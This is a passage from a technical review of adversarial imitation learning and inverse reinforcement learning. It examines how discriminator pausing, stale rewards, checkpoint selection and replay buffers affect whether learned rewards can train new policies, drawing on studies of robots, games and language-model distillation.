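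Chen and colleagues limit their claims to small students. They expect problems with models of around 72 billion parameters or more, because these models' answers before training may rival the teacher's and would then be poor examples of what to avoid.

### Pausing the discriminator

Many adversarial methods pause the discriminator's training so that the learner can catch up. If the discriminator distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's too easily, it gives nearly everything the learner does the same low reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which changes would help.

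Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords to a live melody. Its main reward, for harmony, had led it to repeat a few safe chords, so they added a second reward for sounding natural, supplied by a discriminator trained on real music. After a warm-up, the discriminator was frozen unless its average reward to the model over the last three policy updates was above 1.0, which corresponds to rating the model's chords about 63% likely to be real. Wu and colleagues add that a constantly changing reward is hard to optimise, so the pauses also give the model a steadier target.

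This kind of pause in reward updates ends when the discriminator starts to misclassify the learner's outputs as expert demonstrations, which is also when a permanently frozen reward would become dangerous. The learner may overshoot during the pause, but the next update can correct it.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, used a different criterion for pausing the discriminator when they trained GAIL on Klask, a table-top game in which two players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. They stopped training the discriminator whenever it classified more than 75% of the learner's behaviour correctly. Training was numerically stable but produced a poor player that drifted passively towards the centre of the board. About 20% of its games against itself ended with a peg falling into a goal.

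To find out what the discriminator had learned, Sohm and colleagues took situations from the expert's games and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. The discriminator's score fell as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0, so it had learned that the expert stays near the ball. But the logit varied only between 0.00 and 0.09 over the full range of distances, which kept the estimated probability of "expert" between 0.50 and 0.52. Under GAIL's usual conversion, the reward would vary only between 0.69 and 0.74.

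A discriminator can therefore rank a feature correctly and still train a bad player. Sohm and colleagues warn against treating the narrow range as the cause, though it is an obvious candidate. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the learner could use up to 1.0 and did so almost constantly. The discriminator might have separated the two by speed alone, and the probe didn't vary speed.

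Overall accuracy stayed at 55–60%, which is odd given such an easy clue. The pausing rule may have contributed by stopping the discriminator whenever it began to use the clue. If so, the rule kept the discriminator and the learner balanced but hid a large difference between the learner and the expert.

### Stale rewards in off-policy learning

Even when the discriminator trains continuously, the learner may train on old rewards. Off-policy algorithms need less interaction with the environment because they train repeatedly on stored behaviour. If they also store the reward each action received at the time, those rewards come from earlier versions of the discriminator.

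Stale rewards, unlike a frozen reward, were computed at many different times. Suppose the store in the two-action example holds equal amounts of behaviour from an earlier moment, when the learner chose A 20% of the time, and a later one, when it chose A 95% of the time. Most of the stored A choices come from the later moment, when the reward for A was −0.17, down from +1.39. Most of the stored B choices come from the earlier moment, when the reward for B was −1.39, before it rose to +1.39. The saved rewards therefore average +0.10 for A and −1.22 for B. A learner trained on these averages would keep moving towards A, although at 95% it already chooses A too often.

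The standard remedy is to store behaviour without its reward and score it with the latest discriminator each time the learner uses it. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) and *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) both do this.

Rescoring doesn't remove all the effects of the old rewards. These algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that predicts the total future reward of an action, and its predictions partly reflect the rewards it learned from earlier. The critic's training target shifts because it depends on the reward and the critic's own predictions, both of which change during training.

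Blondé and colleagues tested whether normalising returns, by rescaling them with running averages, would help the critic. Normalisation often helps when rewards vary greatly in size, but in their 2020 experiments on simulated robots it brought no improvement, and it made learning significantly worse on the hopper and the walker. They suggest that the running averages preserve outdated rewards and slow the critic down early in training, when it needs to adapt quickly. The experiments support the advice against normalising, but they didn't isolate this mechanism.

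A penalty on rewards that change steeply between similar inputs did help, and Blondé and colleagues considered it essential in their setting. A larger 2021 study of more than 500,000 trained agents found that more ordinary ways of regularising the discriminator could often work as well.

The recent methods for language models mostly avoid stale rewards by generating new answers for each update. Wiliński and colleagues refit their discriminator before scoring each new batch, and GAD scores the student's new answers with the current discriminator. Generating those answers is a large part of why GAD is so much slower than SODA.

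## Is a reward from earlier in training better than the final one?

A learner partway through training needs up-to-date rewards, but a policy that starts from scratch may do better with an earlier reward. The retraining failures that Sapora and colleagues found involved the final reward, so they don't show whether an earlier version would have worked. Saving the discriminator at intervals is easy, so anyone who plans to reuse a learned reward can choose among many versions. The choice involves a tradeoff, because each version was trained to distinguish the expert from the learner at a different stage of training.

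The table below adds a fourth state to the walking example. The expert never hops, and the learner tries hopping only in the middle of training. D is the output of an optimal discriminator at each stage.

| | On the ground | Hopping | Shuffling | Striding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Early learner's time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D, early | 0 | no data | 1 | 1 |
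| Middle learner's time | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| D, middle | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Late learner's time | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| D, late | no data | no data | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The early discriminator strongly rewards a new policy for getting off the ground, but it doesn't reward striding more than shuffling. The late discriminator does separate the two ways of walking, but only to correct a learner that strides slightly too much, and its training data doesn't include a learner on the ground. The middle discriminator is the most useful for a new policy because it penalises lying down and hopping, and ranks striding well above shuffling. But a policy that maximised its reward would stride all the time, so the reward doesn't fully describe the expert.

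The middle discriminator works well here because the middle learner behaves in many different ways. As in the two-action example, a learner that spent equal time in all the states would be even better. But taking random actions doesn't spread a learner's time evenly across states. An untrained robot falls over and stays down, so its discriminator learns almost nothing about different ways of walking.

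In the half-cheetah experiment by Luo and colleagues, the late discriminators had become inaccurate on poor behaviour but were more accurate than the early ones on high-scoring behaviour. When they saved discriminators less often, so that fewer went into the averaged reward, new policies generally did worse. Luo and colleagues compared these averages with the final discriminator alone, but did not train a policy on a single earlier one.

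### An earlier reward for games with changing levels

Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, deliberately trained new agents on an earlier version of the reward. Their games generate each level at random, which makes it easy for a discriminator to learn differences between levels instead of differences in play. For example, a level with 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies has 60 possible combinations, and the demonstrations cover only three. The discriminator can then identify most of the learner's games by counting objects and enemies, regardless of how the learner plays.

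Their method, DE-AIRL, has the expert and the learner play the same small, fixed set of levels, so the discriminator can't use the layout to tell them apart. It learns a state-only AIRL reward on those levels, and a new agent trains with that reward on the full range of levels. Sestini and colleagues were concerned that the final reward might have overfitted and lost the signal it gave to earlier policies. They therefore trained the discriminator on older learner data too, and took the new agent's reward from an earlier iteration. They give no rule for choosing that iteration.

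They tested the method on four tasks. In the MiniGrid task, the agent walks through two or three connected rooms to reach a goal. The other three are in DeepCrawl, a dungeon game, where the agent has to collect only red potions, find its way through a maze, or attack an enemy only from a distance. The table shows the average true reward per episode on the full range of levels.

| Task | Fixed levels used | DE-AIRL | GAIL, same levels | GAIL, 100 levels |
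|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid rooms | 40 | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions | 20 | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze | 20 | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack | 20 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

DE-AIRL's agents came close to the expert on all four tasks, with one demonstration per fixed level. When Sestini and colleagues applied AIRL directly to the full range of levels, 100 demonstrations were not enough for any task. With 1,000, AIRL came close to the expert on three tasks but fell short on ranged attack. The comparison with GAIL is less informative because GAIL's policies were transferred to the new levels without further training, while DE-AIRL's agents trained on them.

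An earlier reward therefore passed a retraining test on levels that the demonstrations didn't cover. But this doesn't show that the final reward would have failed. The ablation tested rescaling rewards to a fixed mean and spread, and using extra learner data, and both helped on most tasks. It did not compare checkpoints, so the fixed levels and the other changes could fully explain the result.

### Rewards for reasoning in language models

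*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) provides more recent evidence on how a learned reward and the learner's quality can diverge during training. Its method, R-AIRL, trains language models on worked answers to maths, science and medical questions. The discriminator scores the last token of an answer, every 15th token or every token.

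R-AIRL also changes the discriminator's training examples by counting a student's answer as positive if its final result matches the teacher's. The negative examples are the student's mismatched answers and copies of the teacher's answers with errors inserted. If all the teacher's answers were positive and all the student's were negative, the discriminator could succeed by recognising the teacher's writing style. Even if the student answers every question correctly, the discriminator still has to distinguish sound reasoning from corrupted reasoning, so its signal need not vanish at convergence.

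Answer matching raised a 3-billion-parameter student's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 31% to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when Fanconi and colleagues also added the inserted errors. So the ordinary contrast between teacher and student had produced a reward that was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right.

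During training, Fanconi and colleagues tracked the learned reward, the discriminator's accuracy and the student's accuracy on held-out questions. They warn that the reward can rise, or the discriminator's accuracy can fall towards 50%, without lasting improvement in the answers. They call this *reward–task decoupling* and found it more often when the discriminator scored more tokens. They think scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on GSM8K, final accuracy was 85.8% with a reward on the last token, 78.8% with one on every 15th token and 38.4% with one on every token. Fine-tuning directly on the demonstrations gave 70.1%. Across three models and three datasets, the best of the three rewards beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases.

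The reward that trained the worst of these students was still useful for ranking answers. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from that student and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%. Ranking helped in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and reward. It also helped in all 18 cases where the answers came from a separately fine-tuned Qwen model that the rewards had not been trained against, with gains of 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rewards were not tied to a single student.

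However, ranking optimises a reward much less strongly than training does. Choosing the best of 16 samples can make any particular answer at most 16 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, so it can find and repeat answers that the reward wrongly favours. Voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward, can also work better than ranking. On GSM8K, with 16 answers from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting raised accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 8.3 to 11.3 for ranking by reward. Ranking did better than voting when there were few answers to choose from. With only two, it gained 5.4 to 6.4 points and voting gained 0.3.

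Fanconi and colleagues also used the rewards to locate errors. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or arithmetic operator in each, and looked for the steepest drop in reward from one scored position to the next. With a reward on every token, this drop fell within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases across the three models, against about 12% by chance. Their highest figure, 86.1%, counts any drop within seven tokens of the error, which would happen 56% of the time by chance. The discriminators had also trained on similar inserted errors, so this test doesn't establish how well they find the mistakes that models make on their own.

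### Choosing a checkpoint without the true objective

The discriminator's accuracy is the easiest guide to obtain, since it requires only data that training already produces. Very high accuracy can be a warning. When Sestini and colleagues gave ordinary AIRL 40 demonstrations on the full range of MiniGrid levels, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero, which they took as a sign that it was recognising levels instead of behaviour. Accuracy near 50% may mean either that the learner matches the expert or that the discriminator is too weak to tell them apart, as in the Klask experiment. Accuracy against the current learner also doesn't show what rewards an untrained policy would receive.

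Experimenters could get more information by saving behaviour from every stage of training and scoring all of it with each saved discriminator, much as Luo and colleagues did. A discriminator that gives the learner's early falls higher scores than its later walking is a poor choice for retraining. This check doesn't require the true reward, provided that the learner did improve. It can detect forgetting, but it doesn't show how well a discriminator would score behaviour that no saved learner tried.

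If a discriminator rates held-out demonstrations much lower than the ones it trained on, it has probably memorised its training data. This check would not detect the problem with the late discriminator in the walking example, which rates new recordings of the expert the same as the old ones.

A related problem is *blind model selection*, which means finding the best policy in a training run without the true reward. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) studies it with a discriminator that estimates whether one state can directly follow another. The learner gets a higher reward for reaching states that are one step away from the expert's. On three of five simulated robots, the learner's return under this reward rose and then fell over 3 million steps, while its true return did not. The paper attributes the fall to the discriminator becoming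 more accurate. Dividing the learner's return by the expert's return under the same discriminator largely corrected for this. Policies chosen by this ratio had true returns 2% to 4% below the best in their runs.

The same ratio would be a bad way to choose an adversarial reward. Under GAIL's usual conversion, the middle learner in the walking example earns 27% of the expert's return under its own discriminator, and the late learner earns 97%. The late learner is the better policy, as the ratio suggests. But a new policy trained on the late reward would shuffle all the time, while one trained on the middle reward would stride. The best policy and the best reward can therefore come from different stages of the same run.

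The most direct method is to train a new policy on the reward from each of several checkpoints, but few studies have done this. Zhang and colleagues tested late checkpoints, all saved after they considered the reward learned. They mention that the ant's reward was still being learned after 4 million of its 10 million steps, but they tested no checkpoint from that period. Their good results suggest that the choice among late checkpoints doesn't matter much, but not whether early checkpoints are better or worse than late ones.

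McKinney and colleagues found that preference-based rewards learned alongside a less trained half-cheetah were better for new policies, which hints that earlier rewards may be better. However, they compared separate runs with equal numbers of preference comparisons. An early checkpoint from a single run would have learned from fewer comparisons as well as from a weaker learner. They also caution that training the learner less may not help in larger problems.

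After retraining, an experimenter still has to judge the new policies. Lazzati and colleagues' condition suggests a way to do this without the true reward, because a policy whose visitation distribution is close to the expert's must perform nearly as well. The experimenter could train a fresh classifier to separate each new policy from held-out demonstrations, and prefer the checkpoint whose policy is hardest to separate. This takes a lot of compute, since ten checkpoints with five random seeds each would require 50 training runs. The comparison also doesn't work if the reward is meant for a changed environment, where the expert would behave differently. A short test could also select a reward that fails under longer training, as the glucose-control reward did in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

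Choosing the checkpoint by an outside measure can avoid some of these difficulties. From each run, Fanconi and colleagues kept the weights with the best validation accuracy. Training used only demonstrations, but choosing a checkpoint this way required correct answers. This is reasonable when answers are easy to check, and it takes far fewer checked answers than training on them would. For a robot's gait or the quality of an essay, a person or another model would have to do the scoring, and would bring its own biases. If the scores are noisy, picking the highest of many also favours checkpoints that scored well by luck.

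Experimenters could also have a judge label a fixed set of examples, then test how well each saved reward ranks them, without retraining. R-AIRL's results suggest caution about this test. On GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the reward on every token scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two rewards. The comparison isn't exact, because each reward ranked answers from its own student. Yet the student trained on the every-token reward got fewer than half as many questions right as the student trained on the last-token reward.

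## Does data from earlier learners make the reward less dependent on the current one?

An experimenter can store the learner's earlier behaviour in a replay buffer and keep training the discriminator on it. The reward then changes more slowly and retains more information about early mistakes. It still depends on the learner, because the discriminator compares the expert's behaviour with a mix of the learner's past and current behaviour.

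### Forgetting and the first buffers

As in the walking example, a discriminator trained only on data from the latest learner eventually gets no examples of the robot lying down. The same weights produce the scores for lying down, shuffling and striding, so an update that separates shuffling from striding can also raise the score for lying down. No later example corrects that error unless the learner falls again.

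In 2017, Fu and colleagues blamed this forgetting for making final rewards hard to optimise from scratch. As a partial remedy, they added samples from the previous 20 iterations to the discriminator's learner data, both for AIRL and for the whole-trajectory method. On the ant, where each iteration collected 10,000 steps, that comes to 200,000 older steps. Their results don't isolate the effect of these older samples, so they may account for some of AIRL's success with changed dynamics.

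Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, also gave AIRL's discriminator more learner data, but for a different reason. They worried about overfitting, since each rollout lasted only 1,024 steps. They describe the original AIRL implementation as using only the latest rollout. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' appendix, though the released code may have differed from the paper.

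Their version used the last k rollouts and ran k rounds of policy training for each round of discriminator training. All the data therefore came from after the previous discriminator update, so it was a larger sample of recent behaviour rather than a long history. The learner also trained more between discriminator updates, which could have affected the results by itself.

On Catcher, a game of catching falling blocks, the larger dataset improved results more than any other change tested, and the best versions came close to the expert. On the racing game Enduro, the learner went from scoring zero to scoring some points, far below the expert's 400 or more. The larger dataset also made the discriminator much less likely to reject new recordings of the same expert, so it did reduce overfitting. But on Enduro, compressing the images reduced overfitting more and helped the learner less. Tucker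 and colleagues concluded that extra learner data may have some other benefit not captured by this check.

### What the buffer does to the density ratio

Suppose a share ρ of the discriminator's learner data comes from a store of older behaviour, with distribution p_old. The learner's side of the comparison becomes

p_mix(x) = (1 − ρ) · p_L(x) + ρ · p_old(x),

and the optimal discriminator's logit becomes ln p_E(x) − ln p_mix(x). The current learner is still in the formula, but with less weight.

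In the next table, the expert again chooses A 80% of the time, and the current learner has overshot to 95%. The last column shows how often a new policy would choose A if trained on the frozen reward with an entropy bonus of weight 1.

| Discriminator's learner data | A / B in that data | Reward for A / B | New policy's use of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current learner only | 95% / 5% | −0.17 / +1.39 | 17% |
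| Half current, half from learners at 50% A | 72.5% / 27.5% | +0.10 / −0.32 | 60% |
| Half current, half from learners at 20% A | 57.5% / 42.5% | +0.33 / −0.75 | 75% |

In this example, older data make the reward better for a new policy but worse for the current learner. The learner should choose A less often, but both mixed rewards lead it to choose A even more. The reward also changes less when the learner changes. If the learner goes from choosing A 95% of the time to 90%, the reward for B falls by 0.69 in the first row but only 0.09 in the second.

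The buffer also contains states that the learner no longer visits. If half the walking robot's data come from the early learner, which spent 85% of its time on the ground, and half from the late one, GAIL's reward is 0 on the ground, 0.85 for shuffling and 1.03 for striding. With the late learner's data alone, shuffling had the highest reward and there were no data from the ground.

This works only if the buffer goes back far enough. Suppose the robot spends the first 50 of 500 iterations on the ground. At the end, a tenth of the data in a buffer that keeps everything is from that period, but a buffer of the last 20 iterations has none. With a short buffer, the reward also becomes flat again once the learner has matched the expert for longer than the buffer covers. Sapora and colleagues keep all past trajectories in IRL++. They compare this to switching from online gradient descent, which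 responds to the latest error, to follow-the-regularised-leader, which fits all the errors so far.

A long buffer can make imitation less accurate. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* notes that training on a replay buffer matches the expert to a mixture of all the policies seen in training, rather than to the latest one. If past learners chose A too rarely, the current one can make the mixture match only by choosing A too often. In principle, importance weights can correct this by multiplying each stored example by its probability under the current learner divided by its probability in the buffer. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and the paper reports good results without the weights. The correction would also be counterproductive for anyone who wants to reuse the reward, because it would restore the dependence on the current learner and give almost no weight to the old falls.

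Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, avoid the mismatch with AILBoost, a method that returns a weighted collection of policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode. AILBoost gives each policy's stored data the same weight as the policy itself, and lowers the weights of older policies every time it adds a new one. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with the same mixture that the user will run. Chang and colleagues report that AILBoost outperformed Discriminator-Actor-Critic on simulated control tasks. Its reward still depends on the learners, because it is used to choose which policy to add to that particular collection.

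### Which probability should AIRL's discriminator receive?

AIRL's discriminator receives the learner's action probability so that the network has to learn only the expert's part. With a buffer, the learner data no longer come from one policy. Let π_mix(a | s) be how often the buffer's data show action a in state s, and let π_in be the probability that the algorithm supplies. At the optimum,

f(s, a) = ln π_E(a | s) + ln [p_E(s) / p_mix(s)] + ln [π_in(a | s) / π_mix(a | s)].

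The last term disappears only if the algorithm supplies the mixture's probability. Fu and colleagues use the current policy's probability in their formula, and they don't mention changing the formula in their note on the buffer. The error can be large. In the second row of the table, if the algorithm supplies the current learner's probabilities of 95% for A and 5% for B, f is +0.05 for A and −3.31 for B. A new policy trained on that f with the entropy bonus would choose A 97% of the time. If the algorithm instead supplies the mixture's probabilities of 72.5% and 27.5%, f is ln 0.8 for A and ln 0.2 for B, and the new policy chooses A exactly 80% of the time.

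Finn and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that, for whole trajectories, the density should be a "fusion distribution" over the past generators when old samples stay in the data. If the buffer holds equal amounts of data from each past policy, this density is the average of the probabilities that those policies give to the trajectory. The algorithm can calculate it exactly if it keeps the old policies.

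For single steps, a plain average of the old policies' action probabilities gives the wrong π_mix. A policy that rarely reached mid-stride contributed few mid-stride examples, so it should get little weight there. The correct weights depend on how often each policy visited each state, which the algorithm doesn't know. Fitting a separate policy to the buffer's actions by behavioural cloning could avoid this problem by estimating π_mix directly.

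Even with the right probability, the state ratio still affects f, and with a long buffer it does so even after the learner matches the expert. With the walking robot's half-early, half-late buffer, the ratio adds 0.59 to f at each striding step and 0.29 at each shuffling step, so a new policy would stride more than the expert does. Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL can recover the true reward therefore doesn't directly apply to a discriminator with a long buffer.

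### Stored comparisons in language-model distillation

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a buffer to GAD, the adversarial distillation method that produced very long answers when its discriminator was frozen. The buffer stores comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Half of each discriminator batch comes from the buffer and half from the current student. The stored comparisons replace fresh ones, so the discriminator sees the same number of examples as in GAD. The student still trains only on its own new answers.

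Their main theorem extends the density-ratio result to any source of student answers. If q(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x in the discriminator's student data, the best score is

r(x, y) = ln [p_teacher(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. The proof takes two answers, y and y′, and looks at how often the discriminator sees each of them as the teacher's answer against the other as the student's. These comparisons occur in the ratio p_teacher(y)q(y′) to p_teacher(y′)q(y), and the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of that ratio. The formula gives the right gap for every pair at once, so it minimises the whole loss. Changing the pool therefore changes the reward itself.

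In Ma and colleagues' example, as with the first learner in the two-action example, the teacher chooses A 80% of the time and the student 20%, so the reward gap between A and B is ln 16, or 2.77. If the stored answers are half A and half B, mixing them equally with the student's answers gives 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. Ma and colleagues regard the smaller gap as an advantage because the reward depends less on one snapshot of the student and still ranks A first.

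The example is a favourable case. If the student has instead overshot to 95% A, the same pool changes the reward gap from −1.56, which would correct the student, to +0.42, which pushes it further towards A. Even in the original case, pooling shrinks the gap and so weakens the correction. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the old student, the fresh reward brings the student to the teacher's 80%, but the pooled reward brings it only to 65%.

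The discriminator's total loss is also at least ρ times its loss on the pool of stored comparisons. If ρ is one half, a total loss of 0.1 means the loss on the pool is at most 0.2. This follows directly from how the loss is built, but it shows why old mistakes continue to affect the discriminator while examples of them remain in the pool.

The third result gives a condition under which pooling makes the estimated reward more accurate. A discriminator trained on fresh answers has no bias, by assumption, but its estimates vary from one training run to another. Pooling may reduce this variance, but it adds a bias because the pool doesn't represent the current student. The pooled estimate has the lower mean squared error if pooling reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias. In the example above, the bias in the gap is about three quarters of a point, so pooling would have to reduce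 the gap's variance by almost 0.6. Ma and colleagues assume this reduction without measuring it, and it isn't guaranteed because the batch is no larger than before.

The condition also measures error against the ideal reward for the *current* student, so it is about whether old data can help estimate a policy-dependent reward. A reward that was accurate in this sense would still change with the student.

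Ma and colleagues reused GAD's teacher answers and training schedule. They trained two students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in three pairs of runs each. The runs in a pair differed only in whether the discriminator used the pool. Three other language models judged the results on four sets of prompts. The table shows scores averaged over the four sets, where 50 means parity with the reference answers.

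| Student | Judge | Before distillation | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points on average and raised the score in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. These combinations share prompts and answers, so they are far from 24 independent tests, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The gains are small in absolute terms but large compared with GAD's own, which for the Qwen student were about one point or less by two of the three judges' scores.

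Ma and colleagues also tested the discriminator on the current student's answers just before each of 748 updates. Its accuracy fell below 50% once with the pool and six times without it. The lowest accuracy was 46% with the pool and 41% without it. Accuracy also varied less over training with the pool, with a standard deviation of 0.068 compared with 0.087. These figures come from one run of each method, and each discriminator faced a different student, so a steadier student could explain some of the difference.

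The discriminators averaged about 90% accuracy at telling the students from the teacher in both runs, so this experiment provides little information about the stage when the learner matches the expert and the reward becomes flat. The pool also held only 4,096 comparisons, or about 16 updates' worth, so by the end of training it contained nothing from roughly the first 730 updates.

### RARO's full history

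Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, keep a much longer record of earlier learners' answers. Their method, RARO, uses only expert answers to train a language model, the student, to reason. The discriminator, which they call a critic, is the same model in a second role. It reads an expert's answer and a student's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The student earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and a smaller one for a tie. Half of the critic's comparisons use answers from the current student, and half use answers from a buffer of all past students' answers.

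On DeepMath, a set of maths problems, a student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with the buffer and 35.4% without it. The version without the buffer scored lowest of the five that each lacked one component, though the one whose critic gave no reasoning scored 35.9%. The margins of error, about two points, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

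In training runs without the buffer, the critic's own reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues infer that the student was cycling through tricks, reusing each one once the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic output a tie by default, and the student stopped improving. The buffer probably helped because it keeps every old trick in the critic's training data, so the student gains less by returning to one.

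But the full history did not make the reward stationary. In poetry writing, both the student's and the critic's rewards still oscillated with the buffer in place. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may prefer very different answers at different training steps.

The finished critic was still useful for ranking. Using it to choose among 16 answers from the trained student in a knockout tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for one with 7 billion parameters. As with R-AIRL's rewards, though, ranking optimises against the critic much less strongly than training would. Training a new student on this critic would also require an expert answer to every training question, since the critic scores answers only by comparing them.

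### Does a buffer help a new policy?

Fu and colleagues added their buffer to help with retraining. Tucker and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues instead measured the performance of the learner that trained alongside the discriminator. Their results are good evidence that old data can stabilise adversarial training. But a buffer can help the current learner and a new policy to different degrees, and in the two-action example it helps one at the expense of the other.

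Ma and colleagues came closest to testing the reward separately from its student. They used the final discriminators from one pair of runs to score the same answers, eight from the warmed-up student to each of 128 prompts. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool had changed the reward somewhat. The comparison doesn't show which ranking was better. An outside judge's scores for the same answers would have helped settle that.

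The more direct evidence, from the earlier experiments on robots and games, suggests a modest benefit. A buffer of data from earlier learners improved Sapora and colleagues' plain IRL reward, but less than resets did. Even with a buffer, GAIL's rewards were far less consistent than Luo and colleagues' averaged rewards. In DE-AIRL's ablation, extra learner data helped on most tasks.

One reason for the limited benefit may be that a buffer contains only what one sequence of learners did, and a new policy can make mistakes that none of them made. The buffer also fills with good behaviour as the learner improves, which the discriminator is still trained to score low. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that such successful episodes significantly hindered imitation even without a new policy to train.

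Ma and colleagues' paired runs would make a good retraining test. Each pair already provides two discriminators that differ only in their use of the pool, so one could freeze both and train a new student on each, starting from the original model. A third run with a pool that reached back to the start of training would show whether the pool's length matters. If the density-ratio argument is right, the longer pool should help the new student more than the 16-update pool does, even if it is worse for the student trained alongside the discriminator.

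## Does fully training the policy at each step give a reusable reward?

Classical IRL methods, unlike GAIL, train a policy to convergence on each candidate reward before changing that reward. This can help make the final reward reusable, because a reward that has already trained one policy should be able to train another. But the reward's loss function and the entropy bonus matter as much as full training, and the best-known experiments in favour of these methods did not fully train the policy at each step.

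### A game between a reward and a policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe GAIL and many other imitation methods as versions of one game. One player chooses a policy π, the other chooses a reward r, and the reward player's payoff is the expert's return minus the learner's:

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r).

Swamy and colleagues prove that if the game between the policy player and the reward player ends within ε of its equilibrium, the policy's true return over T steps is at most 2εT below the expert's. This guarantee covers the policy but not the reward. If the policy player copies the expert exactly, the payoff is zero under every reward, so a constant reward does as well for the reward player as any other.

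Classical IRL optimizes the policy for the current reward, while GAIL's objective, as Ni and colleagues write it, optimizes the reward in response to the current policy. Sapora and colleagues call the classical methods "dual" and methods that update both the policy and the reward in small steps "primal". The random policy resets in IRL++ are a compromise, since they make training more dual at first and more primal later.

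Full training has one clear theoretical advantage. Suppose π_k fully optimises the reward r_k in each of K rounds, so the expert never beats π_k under r_k. Suppose also that the reward player's average payoff comes within ε of what the best single fixed reward would have earned. Then for any allowed reward r, including the true one,

(1/K) Σₖ [J(π_E, r) − J(π_k, r)] ≤ (1/K) Σₖ [J(π_E, r_k) − J(π_k, r_k)] + ε ≤ ε.

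At least one π_k must therefore perform within ε of the expert under the true reward. Because that π_k was fully trained on r_k, a new policy fully trained on r_k should do equally well, provided that r_k has no other optimal policies that are worse under the true reward. If the policy instead takes only a small step on each reward, the average policy can be just as good, but a good π_k is not evidence that r_k can train a new policy well, because π_k may have learned its behaviour from earlier rewards.

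Even with full training, this argument doesn't apply to the last reward alone. In the two-action example, where the expert chooses A 80% of the time, let w be the reward for A minus the reward for B. After each round, the algorithm adds to w the expert's share of A minus the learner's. Without an entropy bonus, a fully trained policy always chooses A if w is positive and B if w is negative. Starting from 0.1, w goes to −0.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, then returns to 0.1 and repeats. The policies choose A in four rounds out of five, so their average matches the expert exactly. But no single reward trains a policy to choose A 80% of the time, and if the algorithm stops when w is −0.1, the final reward teaches a new policy to choose B every time.

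### Adding up the gaps

Maximum entropy IRL removes this cycle by giving the policy an entropy bonus. Suppose the reward is linear in a set of features, r(x) = w · φ(x). Let μ_E be the expert's expected feature totals and μ_k those of the best policy for the current weights, including the bonus. The gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood is μ_E − μ_k, so with step size η the update is

w_{k+1} = w_k + η(μ_E − μ_k).

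Applying it K times gives

w_K = w_0 + η Σₖ (μ_E − μ_k).

The final reward is the starting reward plus the sum of all past gaps, so it remains when the latest gap falls to zero.

The next table shows three rounds of the two-action example, with a step size of 6 and an entropy bonus of weight 1. The last column gives the log-ratio reward that an optimal discriminator would assign if the algorithm refitted it to the same learner each time.

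| Round | Learner's use of A | Gap (expert minus learner) | A minus B, summed gaps | A minus B, refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | +30.0 points | 1.80 | +1.39 |
| 2 | 85.8% | −5.8 points | 1.45 | −0.41 |
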